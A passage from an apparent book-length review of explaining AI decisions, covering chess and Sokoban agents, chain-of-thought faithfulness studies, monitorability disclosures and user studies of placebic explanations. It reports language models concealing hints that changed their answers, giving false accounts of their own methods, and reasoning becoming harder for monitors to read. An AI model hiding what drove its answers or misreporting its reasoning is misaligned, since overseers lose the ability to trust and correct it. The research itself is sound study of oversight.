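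If the improvement is real, the grandmasters gained knowledge that AlphaZero had and they lacked, which is what Fox and colleagues thought people want from an explanation. The grandmasters would have learned it from the examples rather than from a verbal explanation, and they knew enough chess to do so. They saw no names for the concepts, and the researchers warned that their own descriptions might not capture the concepts fully.

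It is less clear that a concept explains any particular move. Schut and colleagues distinguished two kinds of explanation for AlphaZero's choice of a line. The "mathematical reason" is that each move in the line has the highest estimated value, while there may be many conceptual explanations. A list of weights that separates good lines from bad ones may not be what made AlphaZero prefer the good ones. The researchers tested this for known strategic themes by strengthening a theme's pattern inside the network, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme. The grandmasters' scores are evidence that people can learn from the examples, but not that a concept caused AlphaZero's choice.

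Learners taught through examples also get no answers to their objections. One of the concepts involved valuing space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this theme before any teaching, but afterwards rejected its move in another. That move was a pawn advance, and the grandmaster rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's line, White pushes the pawn further and the rook is badly placed. The grandmaster would have seen this by trying the reply against AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggested allowing this kind of interaction in future studies.

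### Plans inside a network that does not search

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives. Many agents trained this way choose actions directly from what they observe, without a search tree. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers on making such agents understandable. A common technique highlights the parts of the input that most affected an action. Baier and colleagues object that this does not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective.

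An agent without a search program may still plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned from 250 million steps of play, without being given a search procedure or a model of the rules.

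Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

They tested this with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a fact from a network's internal activity. A probe for one square used only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes predicted the agent's future movements far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network must have computed much of the information.

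The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the agent starts with an obvious route that will not work and replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a game, the arrows predicted what it later did more accurately, as one would expect if it were using the time to plan.

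None of this proves that the arrows affect what the agent does, so Bush and colleagues tested it with 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short way or a long way, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. With random patterns of the same strength, it walked the long way in 28% to 34% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 4% to 32%.

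The interventions are strong evidence that the agent acts on these plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it consists mainly of selected examples.

### Whether the plan is the reason

Suppose someone watching the agent asks why it is walking away from the nearest box. The arrows could show that it is going round to the other side to push the box left. The watcher could not have known this, because the push has not happened yet. A number-by-number account of the network's activity would only list steps, as FF's trace does. The plan is more useful because it is about boxes and squares and lets the watcher predict what the agent will do.

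But if the watcher asks "Why the long way rather than the short way?", the plan only repeats the decision. In the altered levels, the arrows and the agent both follow the long route because researchers interfered with the network, and the arrows don't show that. In an ordinary level, the reason for a detour may be that the short route would leave a box stuck against a wall. Anyone who knows the rules can check this by looking at the puzzle, without a probe.

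A plan inside a network may also have lost its influence by the time the network produces a move, so reading out the plan may not give the reason for the move. The evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) showed that a simple probe of Leela's network, running without search, could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line.

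Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed how explaining a move by signs of look-ahead could go wrong. Leela's network has 15 layers, and they calculated which move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each one. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network found the winning move in an earlier layer and then chose a different one. Most of these puzzles (87%) involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, including the later moves of the winning line, so an explanation based on them would often give a sacrifice as the reason for a quiet move.

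Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. To test this, they steered the network's activity away from safety, and it then played the winning move in 72% of the puzzles. The other 28% remain unexplained. For the puzzles it solved after steering, a true answer to "Why didn't you sacrifice?" is that the network had found the sacrifice but favours safe moves. That answer is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the network in sharp positions.

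In 97% of the puzzles, the network's estimate of the game's result was also better after the winning move than after the move it played. Leela normally runs a tree search like AlphaZero's, which uses those estimates, and Sandmann and colleagues found that the search would give the winning move almost all the weight. A player who asks about the sacrifice can therefore get a better answer by letting Leela search, because the tree will contain the moves that make the sacrifice work.

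## Reasons that language models give for themselves

FF's scores and AlphaZero's visit counts are true, but most questioners learn very little from them. By contrast, a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, usually responds with a clear reason in the questioner's own terms when asked why it gave an answer. But that reason may have played no part in producing the answer.

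### Faithful, plausible and useful

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought's faithfulness as how closely its steps match the reasoning mechanisms the model actually used.

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it. It is useful if it tells that person something they need to know and didn't already know. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

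Suppose a language model assigns the vans, and its instructions include a note that the manager would like A to go. The model picks A. When a programmer deletes the note and runs the model again, it picks B.

| Explanation | Plausible? | Faithful? | Use to the dispatcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Only A is light enough for the bridge." | Yes | No | Enough to approve today's plan |
| "The manager's note asked for A." | Yes | Yes | A warning to check the model's choices when there is no note |
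| A printout of every calculation in the network | No | Yes | None |

A reader can judge from the text alone whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. Yet researchers often treat written reasoning as evidence of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in a model or a dataset, and estimated that 244 of them also treated the technique as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

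### How a model added 36 and 59

In one small case, researchers could compare a model's method with the model's own account of it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its own models. They looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some of these patterns trigger others.

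The model can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found that it uses parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another works out the last digit, using a memorised association between a 6, a 9 and a final 5. The model then combines the results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch between this explanation and the model's internal steps comes from training. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but it has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance, so it develops its own methods.

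The two accounts answer different questions. A child who expected 85 and asks "Why 95?" needs to hear about carrying. Six and nine make 15, so an extra ten goes in the tens column. This reason is part of the arithmetic, just as the weight limit is part of the van task, and the child can check it on paper. The rough estimate near 92 would not help the child.

Someone who asks how the model got 95 because they want to rely on it for longer sums needs to know about the parallel paths. Carrying works for numbers of any length. The parallel paths find a rough size and a last digit, which are enough to determine a two-digit answer but not the middle digits of a longer one. A person who believed the model's account of carrying would therefore trust its long sums more than its method for short ones justifies.

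"I carried the 1" describes a correct way to add, but it is a false report of what the model did. Reconstructive explanation also separates the explanation from the method, but its designers did this deliberately and could label the result. The model's reply is worded as a report, and nothing in it tells the reader that the model used a different method.

Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that its tools may introduce artefacts. The evidence that the parallel paths exist is therefore better than the evidence that nothing else contributed. The researchers can check some findings by altering the model's internal activity. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

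The researchers also found that the same model's written reasoning can be faithful on one problem and not on another. For the square root of 0.64, its text matched an internal step of finding the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, its text described a calculation that they found no sign of in the model. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

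### Planting a hint

Tracing takes hours of work for a prompt of a few dozen words, so most tests of faithfulness rely on behaviour instead. The usual method is to plant a hint and see whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it:

1. Researchers ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, usually a wrong one.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
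4. They check whether the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint's influence.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases from step 3 that pass step 4. If a model answers C on its own but B after reading that a professor favours B, the professor's opinion very probably caused the change, and an explanation that doesn't mention it leaves out a cause. In multiple-choice tests, a model may also pick the hinted option by chance. To reduce this risk, *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

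*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the most prominent of these experiments, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful texts were longer than the faithful ones, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

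Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always favoured a wrong answer. Five kinds of hint consisted of words added to the question, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were almost unrelated to model size.

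The results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young scored every case in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second method searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any text that contained one as an acknowledgement. A panel of three other models judged the rest.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
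| --- | --- | --- |
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. If a model mentions the professor and then argues for its answer on other grounds, its text would pass the phrase search, but the judge could reject it. Such a text would mislead readers about what decided the answer, so the judge's stricter standard is a closer test of faithfulness.

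Results also vary between studies of the same model. Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

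Tests that use hints towards wrong answers may also overstate how often models acknowledge what influenced them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, their reasoning is least likely to mention an outside influence when it has led to a good answer.

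The person asking may see only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. Using a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that the final answers were short because the models were prompted for one option, not for an account of every influence.

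*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* tests for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, by looking for contradictions in a model's answers to ordinary questions. A model may, for example, give the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justify it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test but were still not entirely faithful.

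### When the model has to write things down

A model can easily use a hint that states the answer outright without writing anything about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that tests with such hints therefore reveal little about harder tasks. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* proposes treating a chain of thought less as the model's account of its reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning.

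METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. According to METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. For example, if a clue is in a cipher that the model can decode only by writing out the letters, the decoding will appear in the chain of thought.

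This is a good reply for anyone who wants to catch a model carrying out a complicated forbidden plan, but it helps less when someone just wants to know the reason for a decision. A language model can probably pick a van without a scratchpad, so the manager's note could affect the choice without appearing in the text. Even when the model needs the scratchpad, a monitor only needs to detect that the model used a clue, whereas a dispatcher wants to know what determined the choice.

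The reply also depends on what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and this has changed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what leading developers had published by October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that a monitor learns less about what the model is doing by reading its reasoning. The range of tasks it can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Press reports attributed this to a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed.

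Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. As models need the scratchpad for fewer tasks, METR's finding applies to fewer of their decisions.

These reports come from the developers and rest mainly on private tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat. Davies and Bearman proposed five indicators that developers should publish, including a faithfulness score, and found that none of the three companies reported all five. They also warned against training that penalises particular content in the chain of thought, because such training can teach a model to hide an intention without changing its behaviour.

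### Whether the reason predicts other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) objected in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests, which count failures, lose their value as models improve and stop falling for hints. This had not happened in Young's experiment, where the hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. But the objection led Mayne and colleagues to propose testing faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

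They gave a model the description of a patient, for example, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. Another language model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer for a patient who differed in one or two details. It guessed once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

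gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide. However, depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

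In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle it gave was plausible, but its choice depended on the sex of the victims.

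Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues took as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes delivered roughly 90% of the gain, even though the models that wrote them had no information about how the original model had reached its answer. Most of what made the explanations predictive was therefore available to other capable models, and an explanation can pass this test without describing the original model's actual steps.

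A questioner can ask a model what change to the question would have changed its answer, then test the explanation directly. If the model says "I would have picked B if the note had not mentioned A", anyone with access to the model can delete the note and ask again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change, then ran them on the edited version. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. This kind of explanation resembles the one the EU's highest court suggested for the refused phone contract, and both may leave out other factors that mattered.

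### Reports about internal states

To find out whether a model can report on its own workings, researchers need a case where they already know the right answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers created such cases by injection. They took the pattern of internal activity that represents a known concept, added it to a model's activity and observed how this affected what the model reported about itself. The text of the conversation doesn't reveal the concept, so a correct report has to come from the internal activity.

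In some conditions the models detected the presence of a concept and named it correctly. Some could also tell their own earlier output from words that the researchers had inserted in its place, by drawing on a record of what they had been about to write. This ability matters when someone asks a model why it wrote something, because sometimes the model did not write it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best of the models tested, but the researchers described the capacity as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

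*Latent Introspection* (2026) shows that a direct question may reveal little. In its baseline set-up, researchers asked a model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one.

These experiments show that a language model's statements about itself are sometimes more than imitations of what people write. But naming an injected concept is much simpler than identifying which of many influences decided an answer. A questioner who receives a single self-report also cannot tell whether it is accurate.

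### Language models as interpreters for a planner

A system can use a language model's fluency without relying on the model's self-knowledge. In one approach Young describes, the model translates a question into a computer program, which then produces the answer. The program's steps are faithful by construction, because the system gets its result by running them. The method works only for problems that a program can express, which include planning tasks.

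The planning assistant built by Fouilhé and colleagues, mentioned earlier, uses language models to translate between the user and a planner. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

1. A language model classifies this as a "how" question about the goal of cooking dinner.
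2. A conventional program works out from the task model which goals the parent would have to give up. The result is the match.
3. A language model puts the result into words: "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

The language model that writes the explanation did not make the decision, so it has no hidden decision process of its own to misreport. The reason comes from the task model, and the program can recompute it if anyone doubts it.

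Fouilhé and colleagues tested the assistant with 131 lay people, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon from 19 possible activities. Each activity was worth points, and there were 224 conflicts among them. One group of 66 could ask questions in their own words or pick from suggestions. The other 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers from simple templates. The same program calculated the conflicts for both groups, so the study compared ways of communicating explanations, not their content.

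The group that conversed with the assistant rated it as significantly more helpful, but their plans averaged 20.8 points out of 27 compared with 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Within this group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but this may be because more motivated people both asked more questions and planned better.

Translation at either end can still introduce errors. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the users' questions and found that the assistant had interpreted 91 correctly. In some of the other cases, it asked for clarification it didn't need. In others, it passed the question straight to the model that phrases the answers, without running the new calculation the question required. Users couldn't tell from the look of such an answer that the calculation was missing. As a partial safeguard, the assistant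 tells users how it has understood a question whenever it does run the calculation.

The researchers did not measure whether the phrased explanations were correct. This matters because the language model selects and summarises results as well as phrasing them. If the program finds that the parent must give up one of two activities, a sentence that tells them to give up both is wrong. So is a summary that leaves out the one conflict they could easily resolve. The language model in An and colleagues' paratransit program did not always keep to the facts, even though it had only checked results to put into words.

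The arrangement also does not make the planner's own decisions clearer. An interpreter that has only the task model cannot report that the planner stopped at the first plan it found, and it will repeat, in fluent English, any mistake in the task model.

Fouilhé and colleagues divided the work this way partly because they considered language models unreliable at complex planning. That argument weakens as the models improve, but a language model that always chose the right van could still give a false account of how it chose. With a separate calculation, the dispatcher can at least check that B is too heavy for the bridge and that going round would cost 6, whichever program wrote the explanation.

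## Whether an explanation informed or only satisfied

An explanation that informs people should enable them to do something they couldn't do before. A dispatcher who learns that van B is too heavy for the bridge can predict that the planner will also keep heavier vans off it, and can object if engineers have since strengthened the bridge. But researchers often test explanations by asking people how they felt about them, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information.

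### What to measure

After the planner explains why it loaded the parcel into van A, researchers could test the explanation's effect on the dispatcher in at least six ways.

| Measure | Test | What a good result shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | Ask whether the explanation was satisfying | The dispatcher liked it |
| Trust | Ask whether the dispatcher trusts the planner, or observe whether they follow its plans | The dispatcher is willing to rely on the planner, rightly or wrongly |
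| Self-rated understanding | Ask whether the dispatcher understands the choice of A | The dispatcher feels well informed |
| Prediction | Describe a new delivery and ask which van the planner will choose | The dispatcher has learned how the planner behaves |
| Spotting errors | Mix good plans with bad ones and ask which are bad | The dispatcher can tell when not to rely on the planner |
| Task performance | Ask the dispatcher to plan a delivery without help | The dispatcher has learned something about the task |

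Satisfaction, trust and self-rated understanding can all rise without the dispatcher learning anything. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that an explanation can even have opposite effects on people's opinions and their performance. An empty explanation is less likely to improve scores on a test of what people can do than to raise their self-ratings, but such a test needs a comparison group that received no explanation, since the dispatcher might have passed without one.

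Tests of ability can also give conflicting results. A program might pick van A because it is first on the fleet list, while the dispatcher hears only that A is light enough for the bridge. The dispatcher may then plan deliveries better but predict the program's next choice worse.

Vasileiou and colleagues measured task performance by counting how many people corrected a truck's journey. Krarup and colleagues studied the explanations people give but did not test whether those explanations helped anyone.

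### A reason with no information in it

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but tells the listener nothing new. The term goes back to an experiment at the City University of New York, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). The experimenters asked 120 people who were about to use a photocopier to let them go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard either "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier, or "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

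| Reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request out of habit, and start to consider its content when agreeing would take some effort.

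The evidence is thinner than the experiment's fame suggests. The difference between 60% and 93% is five people, and the advantage of the real reason for large favours was not statistically significant. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a statistics blog post, pooled both sizes of favour and got agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one, each with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The pooled gap between an empty reason and no reason is well within the range of chance, although pooling hides the contrast between small and large favours that Langer and colleagues had predicted.

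*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two further experiments at copying machines, with 42 and 96 people, and neither replicated the original result. In another experiment, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so people had evidently listened to the reason.

### Placebo explanations from software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with an app that recommends meals. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

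Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten read that the algorithm would use the details to calculate the mother's calorie and nutrient needs, and also saw how certain the system was of each recommendation. The app was a mock-up, so even these "real" explanations described an algorithm that did not exist.

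People's median rating of their trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with a placebic one and 5 with a real one. On the four other questions about trust, the placebic and real groups both had a median of 4. Both also had a median of 4 for feeling that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with 3 for people who saw no explanation. Four people in each of these two groups chose the salad, and nobody without an explanation did.

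The placebo did have some content, because it also promised the "best result" from the recommended meal. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so the promise alone may have persuaded them, without the word "since". Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. Their most useful suggestion was to compare real explanations with placebic ones in future studies, so that any benefit can be credited to the content.

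*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) made this comparison with 189 participants and also tested what they had learned. They had to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but for fewer years. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the correct age after each, and then took a test of ten more without help.

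During practice, one group received no explanations. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative explanation was that the person would live a long time, so they should file later to get higher monthly payments.

| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
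| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The informative group did significantly better on the test than the placebic group. It also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than the group with no explanations, although the difference in average error between those two groups fell just short of significance. Yet people were as satisfied with the program that gave placebic explanations as with the one that gave informative ones.

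People who did well in the test were more satisfied with the practice session, whatever explanations they had received. They filled in the survey after the test, so their ratings may partly reflect how the test had gone.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), had a similar result in chess. A program recommended moves in practice puzzles and gave either a placebic explanation, "This move is the most advantageous", or an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A fork is an attack on two pieces at once. The placebic group scored slightly higher than the informative group in practice. In the test, which had no recommendations, the placebic group's average score fell by 21%, while the informative group's rose by 2%. The informative group did significantly better in the test than the placebic group, but not significantly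 better than the group with no explanations. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Only 70 people's test scores remained after the researchers removed incomplete and very slow attempts.

### In what sense the obvious answer fails

Fox and colleagues gave "because it got me closer to the goal" as an example of stating the obvious, and "This move is the most advantageous" has the same defect. The pension and chess studies support Fox and colleagues' view that such answers fail, in that people learned no more from them than from no answer. But if failing means leaving people dissatisfied, the evidence is against that view, because novices rated the empty answers about as highly as the informative ones.

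The difference between informing and merely satisfying a questioner matters to anyone who builds these systems. A dispatcher who is satisfied with "it got me closer to the goal" stops asking and never learns about the weight limit, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem.

One could reply that such a dispatcher wanted reassurance and got it. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that placebic explanations suit people who only want a quick check, such as a patient who wants to know that a drug is for their illness but not how it works. But that answer informs a patient who suspected a mix-up. If the patient would have received the same answer even after a mix-up, it would reassure them without justification.

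The studies also don't show that empty explanations reliably please people. In both of Shymanski and colleagues' experiments, people who received placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who received none. Only the small study of the meal app suggests that empty explanations increase satisfaction.

### Shorter answers and trust

The contrastive method in Winikoff's study of BDI agents makes explanations shorter by removing what does not bear on the foil. The agent's designer arranges its goals and actions in a tree, in which some branches are alternatives. A full explanation of an action can include the goals it served, the conditions that made it possible or ruled out other options, and the agent's preferences among the options that remained. When the questioner names a foil, the program filters this list:

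- It drops goals that the foil would have served as well.
- It drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the questioner would have asked about those actions if they had seemed odd.
- It keeps the conditions and preferences that matter from the point where the two branches divide.

In the earlier coffee example, this filter cuts the answer from six parts to two. The parts it removes, such as the agent's preference for the kitchen over the shop, would also have been true if the agent had borrowed a colleague's card.

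Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees with at least 20 nodes. Once the full explanations had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant.

He then ran a study with people. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 because the participants failed attention checks and 27 because their answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none.

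Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. People who received no explanation fell in between, at 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and did not differ significantly from either group.

At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They preferred the contrastive one in the first two scenarios and the full one in the next two, with no significant preference in the last two. In the two scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, those who had received it were significantly less sure that the system had acted correctly than those who had received no explanation. Winikoff suspected that overly long or complex explanations reduce confidence.

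He also suggested that some of the results depended on a wrongly guessed foil. In the third scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", which answers someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake. It leaves out that the first side was ready, which someone would want to know if they wondered why the robot didn't wait.

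The fourth scenario seems to have the same problem. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies to a charging station. In Winikoff's published scenario texts, the contrastive explanation was that the drone flew to the station instead of charging because it was not yet there. Most people would be more likely to ask why it had left the rescuer, and only the full explanation mentioned the reason, its low battery. Winikoff recommended asking people for their foil, which would avoid having to guess it.

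The study measured opinions, so the higher trust does not show that anyone learned more. In the first three scenarios, the contrastive explanation repeated a fact that participants had just read in the description, such as the lack of a mixer. At most, they learned which of the known facts had mattered. The systems also acted sensibly every time, so trust was appropriate, and an explanation that raised trust equally when a system was wrong would have scored just as well.

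### Predicting decisions and catching errors

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a slightly different question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

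The explanations also improved language models' predictions of the same kind, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one, which had predicted less well without them. How useful an explanation appears therefore depends on who is predicting. This is a reason for caution about tests, like the one by Mayne and colleagues, that use language models in place of the people who receive an explanation.

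The form of an explanation can also matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, from 2026, compared two ways of telling people what would have changed a system's output. A point explanation gives a single value, such as "B could have used the bridge if it had weighed 3 tonnes", and an interval explanation gives a range, such as "if it had weighed anything up to 3.5 tonnes". Compared with no explanation, only interval explanations significantly improved people's understanding of the system and their demonstrated trust in it. This may be because a dispatcher can work out from the range, but not from the single value, what will happen to a van of 3.4 tonnes.

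People may also prefer the explanation that helps them less. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to a game-playing agent, saw examples of how its behaviour had changed, and decided whether to let it play for them. Some saw the board on which they had given the feedback, and others saw one that highlighted the contrast in the agent's behaviour. Overall satisfaction was almost the same (4.98 and 4.90). People who saw their own board again rated the explanations higher for showing the effect of their feedback, but those who saw the contrast made better decisions about when to rely on the agent.

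For spotting errors, a single accuracy figure can hide what an explanation does. In the study of science and mathematics answers by Palod and colleagues, people who read the language model's full reasoning and people who read arguments for and against its answer were equally accurate, at 60.4%. The rates behind those figures are different:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
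| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The full reasoning helped people recognise right answers but not wrong ones. The groups were small, so the minor differences may be due to chance. Participants rated the full reasoning and summaries of it as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though the full reasoning had helped them recognise right answers.

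### Finding the treasure

The most direct test is to give someone an explanation and see whether they can do what it was meant to help them do. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, did this with treasure hunts on 24 grid maps. Fifty people saw each map in full and wrote a message to guide a partner who could see only the area nearby, which produced 1,200 messages.

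The researchers scored the messages without asking anyone's opinion. A language model translated each message into instructions for a simulated player, which tried to find the treasure. The score was:

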